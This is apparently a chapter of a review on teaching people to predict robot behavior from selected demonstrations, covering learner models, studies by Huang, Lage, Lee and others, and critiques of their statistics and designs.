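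The program also needs a value for τ or λ. If the learner is too forgiving, almost every trajectory fits almost every candidate and no example teaches her much. If she is too strict, she needs only one example. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people are teachable but inexact, so they should benefit from several examples. They tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, kept those at which the probability of the true weights rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last, and chose the one that led to the most distinct examples. They did not use measurements of people to choose the value, so if a model taught people badly, the fault might lie in its tolerance rather than its way of measuring distance.

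### The driving study

The simulated car drove on a three-lane highway with one other car. Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 environments by varying the goal (merge right or drive on) and the other car's position and speed. In 14,144 of them, the car reached its goal without having to deal with the other car at all. The rest fell into three classes, each with two strategies:

| Class | Environments | Strategies |
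|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | stay behind the car ahead, or pass it |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | speed up, or change lanes |

The reward had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The researchers chose reward weights that made the car not overly cautious around other cars, and sampled 1,000 weight vectors for the learner to consider.

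They first tried the examples on simulated learners. For the learner with exact inference, the program chose a single example, because in one environment every wrong candidate would have produced at least a slightly different trajectory. A random sequence of eight examples also taught this learner perfectly, but was nearly useless to all the forgiving learners. The sequences chosen for the Euclidean distance worked fairly well across the different learners.

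Huang and colleagues then recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals. The other 161 were in six groups, one for exact inference and one for each forgiving model. After watching their group's examples, participants saw six new scenes, one for each strategy in the table. For each scene, they picked which of four possible trajectories, two per strategy, best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was the confidence rating for a right answer and minus the rating for a wrong one, so guessing at random with a constant confidence of 4 would average −2.

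Elimination with the Euclidean distance had the highest average score and beat exact inference (p = 0.025). Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one of 40 comparisons. But Huang and colleagues picked this model because it had done best of five, and a standard correction for five comparisons raises the p-value to 0.125. The other forgiving models did not do much better than exact inference. The reward distance did worst of the three distances, though the differences between them were only marginally significant. Whether the model eliminated candidates or re-weighted them made no reliable difference.

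The ranking is plausible because people watching a video can see that two trajectories look alike, but would need to add up five features to apply the reward distance. They also seem to notice differences within a strategy, such as how close the car gets to another car when merging behind it.

The exact model's group saw only one example, but that probably doesn't explain why the model did badly, because the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03). This suggests that more examples of the same kind would not have helped much, though the study included too few sequences to show that one good example is generally enough.

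For passengers, the most important comparison is between selected examples and random ones. Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random environments. To avoid an unusually informative or uninformative set, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness, as judged by exact inference. The group shown the best model's examples scored higher than the random group, but not significantly (p = 0.23), while the exact model's group appeared to score lower. Two thirds of the environments involve no interaction, so eight random ones contain fewer than three informative scenes on average. Even so, the first study could not show that careful selection was better.

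### Seeing only one of two strategies

People tended to do well in test scenes when an example had shown them the correct strategy. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For instance, people who had watched the car merge in front of others tended to expect it to do so every time.

Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that people do more than infer an objective, but a learner who only infers an objective would also show part of the pattern. In the example with three possible costs of mud, two of the three imply that the robot will go through the mud when the detour adds 4 steps. A watcher who has seen nothing yet therefore gives this right answer a probability of two thirds. Seeing only the shorter detour eliminates the cost of 1. One of the two remaining costs implies going through and the other going around, so the probability she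 gives the right answer falls to one half. A single strategy usually bounds the cost on only one side, so even a perfect reasoner can get worse at predicting the other strategy after seeing it. The better evidence against pure inference is that people generalized poorly even though the program had selected each sequence to put as much belief as possible on the true weights.

To measure the pattern, the researchers counted the *helpful* examples for each test scene, meaning those that showed the correct strategy. If there were none, the count was minus the number of examples that showed the opposite strategy. This count correlated with people's scores at 0.83. However, the researchers devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation describes these groups and doesn't test whether the pattern would happen again.

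They then added a term for coverage to the program's goal:

maximize P(w\* | examples) + ν × (number of strategies shown)

The factor ν stays at 0 as long as another example would noticeably raise the probability of the true weights w\*, then switches to 1. The program therefore first chooses examples that teach the trade-offs and then examples that show the missing strategies, using the most informative environment it can find for each. The researchers had already combined imprecise inference with coverage in a workshop abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions* (Huang, Held and colleagues).

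The follow-up study recruited 63 people and kept 53. One group saw the best model's examples with coverage added. The second group saw random environments, one from each of eight strategy classes, including two in which the other car didn't matter.

| Comparison | p, uncorrected |
|---|---|
| Best model against exact inference | 0.025 |
| Best model against random | 0.23 |
| Best model with coverage against random | 0.049 |
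| Random with coverage against random | 0.159 |

Only the combination did significantly better than the random examples, and its p-value of 0.049 was barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses, and almost any correction would push that value above the threshold. The last two rows also don't establish that the learner model added anything to coverage, because the paper reports no test that directly compares the two groups with coverage.

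The paper's overall test of coverage contains an error. It reports F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07 as a marginal effect, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18, which is almost no evidence of an effect. Either number could be wrong, and the thesis repeats both.

The choice of test scenes favored coverage too. The test had one scene for each strategy, so people who had seen all the strategies had seen an example of everything in it. On an ordinary drive, some strategies come up much more often than others, and examples of the rare ones would help less. But passengers may care most about the rare ones, because that is when the car can frighten them.

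### When the learner model is wrong

In the 2019 journal version of the study, Huang and colleagues added an analysis of what happens when the teacher has the wrong model of the learner. Huang reports it in detail in the thesis. The learners are again simulated, but they differ from the ones the program chose its examples for.

Some learners ignored one of the car's features, either acceleration or turning, and teaching became much less effective. Suppose a learner has the correct weights for the four features she considers. In half of the teaching examples, those weights would produce a different trajectory from the car's. Even the strategy would differ in 21 percent of the examples if she ignored acceleration, and in 14 percent if she ignored turning. A learner who uses exact inference would therefore rule out the correct weights.

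Elimination with the Euclidean distance was slightly more robust than the other models. When the learners ignored acceleration, it performed best, as it had with people. Huang suggests that the people in the study may also have overlooked acceleration, since they watched videos and couldn't feel the car brake. This is possible, but the similarity between the two rankings is weak evidence for it.

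Other learners considered a feature that the car ignored, and teaching worked as well as before, but by a lenient criterion. Huang counted the teaching as successful if the learner got the trade-offs among the car's own features right, whatever weight she gave to the extra one. By that standard, someone who knows how long a detour the delivery robot will take to avoid mud has learned its objective, even if she wrongly expects it to go around every carpet, no matter how long the detour.

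In the last test, the learners were either twice or half as forgiving as the program assumed. The more forgiving learners ended up with almost no belief in the true weights, whichever sequence they saw. The less forgiving learners did well with the sequences for the reward and Euclidean distances, but still not with random examples or exact inference's single example. The delivery robot example shows why underestimating the tolerance does more harm than overestimating it. If the robot assumes a tolerance of 0.9, it may choose the first pair of runs, with gaps of 1, and a watcher whose tolerance is 1.8 will learn nothing. If it assumes 1.8, it has to use the floors with three muddy cells, which also teach a watcher whose tolerance is 0.9. A teacher who is unsure should therefore assume a more forgiving learner, as long as some examples can still teach that learner.

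### A model fitted after the fact

The coverage result led Huang to propose a *hybrid* learner, who combines inference with memory. For each trajectory the car might take in a new scene, the model calculates how probable the trajectory is under the objective the learner has inferred, and how similar it is to trajectories she has seen in scenes of the same class. The similarity is zero if she has never seen that strategy in such scenes. The model takes the smaller of the two values. Such a passenger expects the car to merge behind another car only if that fits her idea of its priorities and she has seen it do so before.

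Huang compared the models with the confidence ratings that people had given to each trajectory, averaged within each group.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Inference only, five versions | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Memory only | 0.40 |
| Hybrid, five versions | 0.40 to 0.61 |

Based on the squared correlations, the best hybrid accounts for 37 percent of the variation and memory alone accounts for 16 percent. The worst hybrid does no better than memory alone. The thesis also mistakenly defines similarity as the Euclidean distance itself. Read literally, this means a trajectory would seem more likely the less it resembled the ones people had seen, which contradicts the explanation next to the definition.

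Huang built the hybrid because people had failed on strategies they had not seen, and then tested it on ratings from the same studies, so it was likely to capture at least that failure. Its better fit is good evidence that the inference-only models leave out something systematic, but weaker evidence that the missing part is memory of strategies, since other additions could produce the same pattern. For example, people might first guess the strategy and then work out the details, a possibility that Huang also raises.

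Two further studies would strengthen the case. One would fix the hybrid model in advance and test how well it predicts the ratings of new people who see new sequences. The other would use the model to choose the examples and test whether people learn more from them. Success in the first wouldn't guarantee success in the second, because a model that describes learners better could still pick the same examples as its predecessor, and then people's predictions wouldn't improve.

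### Newer models of the learner

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) criticizes the earlier learner model for another reason. Huang and colleagues sampled the candidate weights once at the start and then updated only their probabilities. If few candidates lie close to the truth, the model cannot represent a person whose estimate is becoming more precise. For example, if the candidate penalties for mud are 1, 3 and 5, the modeled learner can never conclude that the penalty is 3.3.

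The team's next model solves this with a *particle filter*, a large set of candidate beliefs that changes as the lesson goes on. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, update it in these steps:

1. Turn each demonstration into boundaries in the space of weights, as for the perfect learner.
2. Leave the candidates on the correct side of a boundary alone, and reduce the probability of the others exponentially with their distance from it.
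3. If most of the probability has collected on a few candidates, draw a fresh set, mostly from the probable regions.
4. If hardly any candidate fits the new evidence, reset the filter.

Step 3 uses the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. Three equally likely costs of mud have an effective size of 3. After the delivery robot's first two runs, the re-weighting learner's probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 have an effective size of about 2.4. The reset in step 4 is for when a person seems to have learned something but then gets it wrong in a test. Exact inference can't handle this contradiction because it has already eliminated the beliefs that would explain the wrong answer.

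This learner measures distance between sets of weights, whereas the earlier ones compared rewards or trajectories, and this greatly changes how strong a piece of evidence seems. Suppose a watcher believes that mud carries a penalty of 1. Under the reward distance with λ = 1, seeing the robot detour around one muddy cell reduces the probability of her belief, relative to that of the true penalty, to 37 percent of what it was, and a detour around three muddy cells reduces it to 0.7 percent. Under the newer rule with a moderate steepness (a concentration of 2 in the formula), the figures are about 53 and 44 percent. A teacher therefore has much more reason to look for a floor with three muddy cells under the first rule than under the second.

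When lessons combined this model with tests and feedback, people's answers had 43 percent less regret than with a baseline method. *Regret* is the reward the robot would lose by following the person's answer instead of its own best route. The result is encouraging, but the tests let the robot correct its model of the person and the feedback taught people directly, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the learner model is by itself. In the 2022 study, choosing demonstrations based on a model of people's beliefs made people do worse on easy tests and better on difficult ones.

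All these models also assume that one rule describes everybody. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of two simulated robots in small grid worlds, one of them a taxi that had to avoid mud while delivering a package. Narayan then sorted the participants by learning style. Those whose reasoning resembled IRL were the best at predicting what the robots would do. This supports IRL as a description of some people, and perhaps as a way of thinking worth encouraging. But Narayan did not assign participants to a style, so those who reasoned this way may just have been better at puzzles. The result also means that a teacher who assumes IRL has the wrong model of the people who most need help.

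One response is to learn the rule from data instead of specifying it. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) treats the person's current understanding as a quantity that changes over time, and fits a function that predicts its next value from its initial value and everything the person has seen and done since. The function can take whatever form fits the data, but researchers have to collect data on people in each new domain. A function learned from highway driving may be of no use for a robot in a hotel lobby.

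A robot could also keep several models of the person and find out which one applies. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) does this with the robot as the learner. Inferring the person's way of teaching together with the reward reduced the reward that the robot's policy lost. A delivery robot could use the same idea to estimate how forgiving its watcher is. After showing her the first two runs, it could ask her to predict what it will do when going around three muddy cells adds 12 steps. If she says that it will go around, she probably still thinks that mud may cost 5, unless she has miscounted the steps, and the robot should show her the floors where that belief would make its behavior look absurd.

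## Do people infer the robot's goals or copy its past actions?

In most of the learner models so far, the learner infers what the robot wants and uses that to predict what it will do. People can also recall a similar situation and expect the robot to do the same thing again. Suppose a watcher has seen the delivery robot's two original runs, in which it accepted a detour of 2 extra steps around one muddy cell and refused a detour of 4. The next floor has three muddy cells in a row, and going around them adds 4 steps. If she relies on the most similar run, she expects the robot to cross the mud, because it refused a detour of the same length before. If she has inferred that the robot considers crossing a muddy cell as bad as taking between 2 and 4 extra steps, she knows that crossing three is at least as bad as taking 6, and she expects it to go around. The robot does go around, because it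 treats crossing the three cells as equivalent to taking 9 extra steps.

A watcher can copy without a floor plan, without planning, and without knowing what the robot is trying to achieve. But while two near-ties are enough to infer how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid a muddy cell, a copier needs an example that resembles each kind of floor she will have to predict. If the robot had shown her the two floors with three muddy cells, where it accepts 8 extra steps and refuses 10, she would have predicted the new floor correctly. But she would have wrongly expected the robot to go around the mud on the floor with one muddy cell and a detour of 4 extra steps.

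### Choosing examples that let a learner rebuild the policy

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared the two kinds of learner, first in simulations and then with people. A *policy summary* is a small set of states or trajectories chosen to convey a whole policy. They judge a summary by how well a learner could reconstruct the policy from it:

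choose T to maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*), subject to |T| = k

T is the summary, made up of k states and the robot's action in each. M is the learner model, π̂ is the policy this learner would predict after seeing T, and π\* is the robot's real policy. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are. Brown and Niekum fixed how well the learner must do and minimized the number of examples, while here the teacher has a fixed number of examples and maximizes the learner's understanding.

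The result depends on what ρ measures. If ρ counts correct predictions, it gives every state equal weight, however little is at stake. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. A driver who has to decide when to take the wheel loses nothing by failing to predict this, so a summary that teaches her to predict it wastes her time, even if empty roads are common.

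### Two simulated learners

Lage and colleagues use maximum-entropy IRL to model a learner who infers goals. It finds reward weights under which the robot's feature totals would, on average, match those in the summary. Many sets of weights may do this, so the method picks one by assuming as little as possible beyond the evidence. The learner then plans with these weights to predict the robot's actions.

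A modified version of SCOT chooses a fixed-size summary for a learner that uses maximum-entropy IRL. It stops when the summary is full. If it covers all the constraints before then, it fills the remaining space with random trajectories. SCOT was built for a perfect learner, so its summary isn't necessarily the best one for maximum-entropy IRL.

The imitation learner has no concept of reward. It treats all the states as points in a network and connects them by links that are stronger the more similar two states are. The actions in the summary are known, and the learner spreads them along the links. To decide whether the robot will take a particular action in state s, it gives the state a score:

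score(s) = Σ v(s, s′) × score(s′) ÷ Σ v(s, s′)

Here v is the similarity of two states, and the sums run over all the other states. A state in the summary has a score of 1 if the robot took the action there and 0 if it didn't. Every other state gets the weighted average of its neighbors' scores, and the learner predicts the action if the score is above 0.5.

Suppose that in the mud example, similarity halves with each muddy cell and each step of difference. The new floor differs from the refused detour by two muddy cells, so their similarity is 1/4. It differs from the accepted detour by two muddy cells and two steps, so that similarity is 1/16. With no other floors in the network, the score for going around is 1/16 ÷ (1/4 + 1/16), or 0.2, so the learner expects the robot to cross the mud.

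To choose a summary for this learner, the program tries adding each remaining state, has the learner predict all the others, and keeps the state that leaves the fewest mistakes. It repeats this until the summary is full. Unlike SCOT, this procedure selects states directly by this learner's errors.

### Matching the summary to the learner

Lage and colleagues gave both learners both kinds of summary in three simulated tasks.

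| Task | What the agent does | States in summary | More accurate learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | crosses 81 tiles in five colors, worth from −100 to 100 | 24 | goal inference |
| Pac-Man | reaches one piece of food while avoiding a ghost | 12 | imitation |
| HIV simulator | gives a patient one, both or neither of two drugs, based on six measurements | 24 | imitation |

The last column compares the learners when each has the summary meant for it. Goal inference did better in the grid world because the agent there actually maximizes a reward based on tile color. The imitation learner's input included the colors of neighboring tiles, but not a valuable tile further away.

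Each learner usually did best with its own summary, often by a wide margin, but there were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the goal-inferring learner did about as well with the imitation summary as with its own. In the HIV simulator, the imitation learner mispredicted many actions when given one of the IRL summaries, but the policy it predicted would have earned nearly as much reward as the real one, presumably because its mistakes fell where the choice of drug made little difference.

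A teacher who doesn't know how somebody learns could look for a summary that works for both kinds of learner. The team's earlier simulations, in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), suggest that this is possible in some tasks. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, some summaries worked better than others when the teacher had assumed the wrong learner. For instance, an IRL summary of Pac-Man made of two-step trajectories worked better for the imitation learner than those made of longer ones. In the grid world, no summary worked well when the teacher had assumed the wrong learner.

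### How people predicted the agents

For the human study, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the grid world and the HIV simulator. They left out Pac-Man because many people would already have expectations about it, and they disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements in the HIV simulator. Each participant saw one summary, which stayed on the screen while they predicted the agent's action in three practice states and then nine more. Afterwards, participants described in their own words how they had made their predictions.

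The table compares people's accuracy on the nine questions with that of the simulated learners on the same questions.

| | HIV, imitation summary | HIV, IRL summary | Grid, imitation summary | Grid, IRL summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Simulated goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

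In the HIV task, 78 percent of people described some form of imitation, such as looking for the patient with the most similar blood tests, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. People did significantly better with the imitation summary (p < 0.001), as expected if they were copying. This difference is the study's best evidence that a teacher should match the examples to the learner, because it is based on comparing groups who saw different examples rather than on what people said about themselves.

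The size of the advantage is less certain. For their questions, Lage and colleagues picked nine states that preserved the contrast between the summaries and included each action equally often. The simulated imitation learner gained 34 percentage points from the right summary on these states, but only 13 over all the states outside the summary, where it scored 0.89 instead of 0.76. People's 12-point gain would therefore probably shrink with more typical questions. The study also used one summary of each kind per task, so it can't show how much the result depends on those particular summaries.

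In the grid world, the kind of summary made no significant difference. People's descriptions varied more. Of these, 27 percent suggested goal inference, 15 percent suggested imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. People who described inferring the robot's goals got 66 percent of their predictions right, while those who described copying its actions got 27 percent right (p < 0.001).

### Does looking for a goal make people better at predicting?

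We can't conclude from these last figures that passengers should look for the robot's goal instead of copying. As in Narayan's study, nobody assigned the participants to a strategy, so those who found the goal may just have been better at puzzles. The descriptions also came after the test.

The way the answers were classified makes the problem worse. Most people in the goal-inference group wrote that the agent was heading for a blue tile, which was the correct answer. People who looked for a goal and didn't find one would be more likely to write that they had guessed, and their answers would then count as unclassifiable. The group therefore consists largely of people who had inferred the goal correctly.

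The paper doesn't report accuracy for the people whose strategy couldn't be classified, but the other averages imply that it was about 27 percent, the same as for the imitators. So there is no sign that imitators did worse than people with no clear strategy. The difference in accuracy was between people who had found the goal and everyone else.

The examples may also have influenced which strategy people used. In the appendix's list of everyone's answers, 12 of the 20 people whose answers suggest goal inference had seen the IRL summary, compared with 4 of the 14 whose answers it labels as imitation. (The paper's own percentages and test count 11 imitators, not 14.) The numbers are small, but it makes sense that connected trajectories would encourage people to ask where the agent is going, while isolated arrows would encourage them to match colors.

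In a better experiment, researchers would tell some participants to look for a goal and others to look for the most similar example. They would then check whether participants had done so by asking about situations where the two strategies lead to different predictions, such as the one with three muddy cells and a detour of 4.

Even the people who inferred a goal did not reason like the simulated learner. The learner answered every question correctly with the IRL summary but only 22 percent with the imitation summary, whereas the 20 people who described goal inference, eight of whom had seen the imitation summary, did about equally well with either. One likely reason is that the agent stops when it reaches a blue tile. A person who sees a single stop can guess that blue is the goal, but maximum-entropy IRL, which the simulated learner uses, has no such shortcut.

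Most of these people also inferred much less than a reward function. They wrote about taking the shortest path to blue, and only one mentioned ranking the colors. Knowing the goal is enough to predict the agent's path when the direct route is harmless, but not when that route crosses a tile worth −100, because the agent will go a long way around it.

### Maps and bar charts

Besides familiarity, the grid world and the HIV task differed in how easily participants could see where actions led. In the grid world, participants saw the whole map, with the agent's actions drawn as arrows and, in the IRL summary, each trajectory in its own color. They could trace a path from any tile to a blue one. In the HIV task, they saw patients as bar charts with the chosen treatment written above, but no map of where each treatment would lead. To infer the agent's goal and plan with it, they would have had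 to work out from a few examples how the drugs change six measurements.

Lage and colleagues expected the HIV task to make goal inference harder for this reason. They later suggested that unfamiliarity may push people toward imitation, but the study can't separate this effect from that of the missing map. Researchers could test the map's effect by hiding most of the grid, or by adding a chart of what each drug does, and seeing whether people change strategy.

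How the examples were displayed may also explain part of the imitation summary's advantage. In the HIV task, the imitation summary showed 12 separate patient states, while the IRL summary showed four trajectories of three states each. Successive states of the same patient probably resemble each other, so people looking for a match in the IRL summary had fewer distinct cases to choose from. The examples also stayed on the screen, so people could copy them without having to remember them, unlike a passenger who saw her examples last week.

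People were much less accurate than the simulated learners with matching summaries, partly because they paid attention to different features. Some thought that the agent in the grid world was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only color mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts. The program chose examples to suit the simulated imitation learner's fixed measure of similarity, so a person who measures similarity differently may find that none of them is close to the case she has to predict. In the grid world, though, people did better than either simulated learner with the wrong summary, perhaps because they could use more kinds of clues.

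### Imitation and the decision to take over

Menkes, Hallak and Amir continued the approach with a simulated car on a four-lane highway. Their program searches for the set of five short drives from which an imitation learner can best predict the car's actions in other drives. The researchers trained the car well for three of the lanes, but in the leftmost lane it did little except accelerate or brake. After watching a summary of the car's driving, 160 people saw pairs of scenes and chose the one in which they would take over the car. Five of the ten pairs had a correct answer, which was the scene where the car was about to drive badly.

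People who saw a summary that scored high for the imitation learner made a practical decision better than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02), which shows that the score is useful. They weren't necessarily imitating, since the same drives may also help someone who infers what the car is trying to do. Menkes and colleagues didn't include a summary chosen for goal inference or a random one, so we can't tell from the study which learner model a teacher should use.

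In a pilot study, people saw a summary of an agent's behavior and then had to pick that agent out from several others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to pick an agent that collided, regardless of its speed and lane changes. So people match examples to new cases by the features that strike them most, and a program that weights all features equally will not capture this.

### Using both strategies

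Neuroscientists have used people's choices, rather than their descriptions, to distinguish the two strategies. They call repeating what someone else did *imitation*, and inferring the other person's goal and acting on it *emulation*. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017) compared the two explanations and found signs of inverse reinforcement learning, with people tracking what the observed agent valued instead of what they valued themselves.

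*Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2020) reports two studies in which people both copied actions and inferred goals, shifting toward whichever strategy was more reliable at the moment. If the same holds for people watching robots, a person may start by inferring the robot's goal and switch to copying when her guesses keep failing. That would fit the HIV task, where she had little chance of finding the goal. But the participants in these studies were learning from others how to act themselves, while a passenger has to predict what the robot will do, which may call for a different balance between the two strategies.

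People can also combine inference and copying. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023), people in a virtual grid world preferred to copy an agent whose reward function they judged to be like their own. They kept copying it when choosing among new options whose value they didn't know. They had inferred the agent's preferences to decide whether to copy it. Huang's hybrid learner combines inference with memory differently, and needs examples that convey the robot's objective and cover its strategies.

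### Finding out how one person learns

Losey and O'Malley's *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* covers both a robot that infers how a person teaches it and a robot that teaches a person. The teaching robot estimates the probability that the person uses each learning strategy. To predict what she will think after an example, it works out what she would think under each strategy and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. It then uses her responses to infer which strategy fits her.

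The delivery robot could begin by asking its watcher whether it will cross three muddy cells or take a 4-step detour. If she says it will cross, she is probably copying its past actions, and it should show her an example on a similar floor. If she says it will go around, it can focus on narrowing down her estimate of the penalty for mud.

Losey and O'Malley tested the idea only in simulation. They assumed that a person's responses reveal exactly how likely she thinks each possible objective is, and that her strategy stays the same whatever the robot does, although they mention ways to relax the second assumption. The answers in the grid-world study give some reason to doubt that assumption, since the kind of examples people saw may have changed how they reasoned.

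Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, estimate what a person believes about the robot instead of how she learns. Their program keeps a list of candidate policies and asks her what the robot will do in a few situations, chosen so that her answers best reveal which policy she has in mind. It then picks the examples that should most raise her belief in the true policy, and alternates between questions and examples. They considered asking people to describe their beliefs, but found that people often didn't understand the robot well enough to do so. This is another reason to be careful with the descriptions that Lage and colleagues collected.

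They report that personalizing the examples was useful in simulations and a controlled study with 30 people. An advantage of working with policies is that the list can include the mistaken policy of someone who copies the robot's actions, such as crossing the mud whenever the detour adds 4 steps or more, even if no sensible reward would produce it. But someone has to add that policy to the list first. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) instead models the user's belief over reward functions. This again assumes that the user infers a reward, which hardly anyone in the HIV task seemed to do.

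People can also help choose the examples. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar in which users could ask to see the robot in particular situations. Combining the users' choices with the program's led to better results than either alone. Someone who copies the robot's past actions and isn't sure about three muddy cells can then ask to see the robot in them, without explaining why.

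## In what order, and against what expectation, should examples come?

A person who asks to see the robot face three muddy cells has noticed something she doesn't understand. A program that chooses examples for her has to estimate what she doesn't understand, because she learns from an example only if the robot's behavior differs from what she expected.

Suppose the delivery robot has shown its watcher one run, in which it took a seven-step detour around a muddy cell. She now thinks the robot's penalty for crossing mud is between 2 and 10 steps, with every value equally likely. On the next floor, the detour adds 4 steps, so she expects the robot to take it if the penalty is above 4, which she considers 75 percent likely. If the robot goes straight through the mud instead, she rules out every value above 4. If the detour adds 8 steps and the robot goes through, she rules out only the values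 above 8.

| Floor on which the robot crosses the mud | Costs still possible | Share of belief left |
|---|---|---|
| One muddy cell, detour adds 4 | 2 to 4 | 25% |
| One muddy cell, detour adds 6 | 2 to 6 | 50% |
| One muddy cell, detour adds 8 | 2 to 8 | 75% |
| Three muddy cells, detour adds 10 | 2 to 3.33 | 17% |

The share left equals the probability she had given to what the robot then did. Information theorists measure surprise as the logarithm of one over this probability, which is 2 bits for the detour of 4 and 0.4 bits for the detour of 8. The floor with the detour of 4 is therefore the best next example among the floors with one muddy cell.

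How much an example teaches depends on what the watcher already believes. If she already believes that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4, seeing the robot cross the mud on the same floor teaches her nothing, even though the robot's choice is as close as before. Brown and Niekum's SCOT does not account for this difference, because it selects a set of examples that works for a learner with no beliefs about the weights.

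The floor with three muddy cells would surprise her even more, but to learn from it she has to work out that three crossings carry a smaller total penalty than 10 steps, and then divide by three. A teacher has to decide whether to show it to her immediately or start with easier examples.

### Which alternatives do people have in mind?

To calculate what she expected, the program needs a list of the other routes she considered. Standard IRL takes the same shortcut as SCOT, changing one action at a time and assuming that the robot follows its own best policy afterward.

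In one example, a robot on an open floor walks straight across a strip of mud that is one cell deep and so wide that going around it would add 8 steps. Someone who thought the penalty for crossing mud was equal to 9 steps expected the robot to go around, so she learns that the penalty is at most 8. Standard IRL instead compares the robot's route with one where it first steps to one side and then follows its best policy, which is to cross the mud there and come back. That route has two more steps and the same amount of mud, so the comparison shows only that steps carry a penalty. Standard IRL's comparison works if a single step commits the robot to the whole detour, for example because the way around is a separate corridor.

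Lee and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why people don't think of these one-action deviations. First, people explain behavior by comparing it with a few alternatives, not by checking every action at every step. Second, the alternatives they consider follow from some idea of what the robot is trying to achieve, whereas a one-action deviation may not fit any reward. For instance, the robot may avoid one patch of mud and then walk through another.

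On the floor with the wide strip, the shortcut underestimates how much a person learns. It can also overestimate this, as when the robot passes a charging station without stopping. Standard IRL then puts an upper limit on the value of charging, even if the watcher never considered that the robot might charge.

Another solution is to draw the alternative on the screen, so that nobody has to guess it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) presents a display that compares the outcome of the agent's action with the outcome of one it didn't take. The designer still has to choose a useful alternative. On the floor with the wide strip, a display that changed one action and then followed the robot's policy would show a pointless sidestep, while one based on the watcher's belief would show the long detour she expected.

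### From simple to complex

In education, *scaffolding* means making a task easier at first and removing the help as the learner improves. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) suspected that SCOT's examples need scaffolding, because the runs that rule out the most candidate rewards may also be the hardest to understand.

Their program measures the size of the region of rewards consistent with each run. It takes SCOT's runs, adds others that leave larger regions, and shows them in order from the largest region to the smallest. When several runs are about equally informative, it picks the one that looks most like the previous run, then the one with the least clutter. Two consecutive floors might differ by only one muddy cell, which makes it easy to see why the robot changed its route. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning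 Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar principle based on variation theory, which holds that people notice a feature when it changes while its surroundings stay the same.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 162 people in two online experiments with three grid games. In one game, the agent delivered a package while avoiding mud. In another, it chose between two goals, and in the third, it could fetch a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each step. The games showed objects as plain shapes and colors, so participants couldn't tell what they were. After watching the agent, participants had to find the best route in six new layouts per game.

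The first experiment tested whether more informative runs teach people more. Three groups of 18 people saw two or three runs per game, with low, medium or maximum informativeness depending on the group. The groups found the best route in 67, 65 and 61 percent of the tests respectively. The differences weren't significant, and an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect, but there is no sign of the advantage the theory predicts. The participants also rated the most informative runs as the least informative.

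The second experiment, with 108 people and five runs per game, compared three sequences: simple to complex, the same runs in reverse, and only complex runs. Reversing the order made almost no difference. People who saw only complex runs did better on hard tests than those who saw them go from simple to complex (46 against 34 percent, p = 0.05), but slightly worse on easy and medium ones.

Both sequences used the same runs, so comparing them should isolate the effect of order. However, Lee and colleagues also write that the lesson always ended with SCOT's runs. If that applied to the reversed sequence too, the two sequences differed only in their first two or three runs, and the experiment provides little evidence about order. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the result to the measure, which relies on one-action deviations, so its ranking from simple to complex may not have matched how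 difficult the runs were for a person.

Visual choices had a clearer effect. On hard tests, people scored 45 percent when consecutive runs looked alike and had little clutter, and 31 percent when runs were chosen to be as dissimilar and cluttered as possible (p < 0.001). The gain over an ordinary selection is probably smaller than these 14 points. There was no effect on easy or medium tests.

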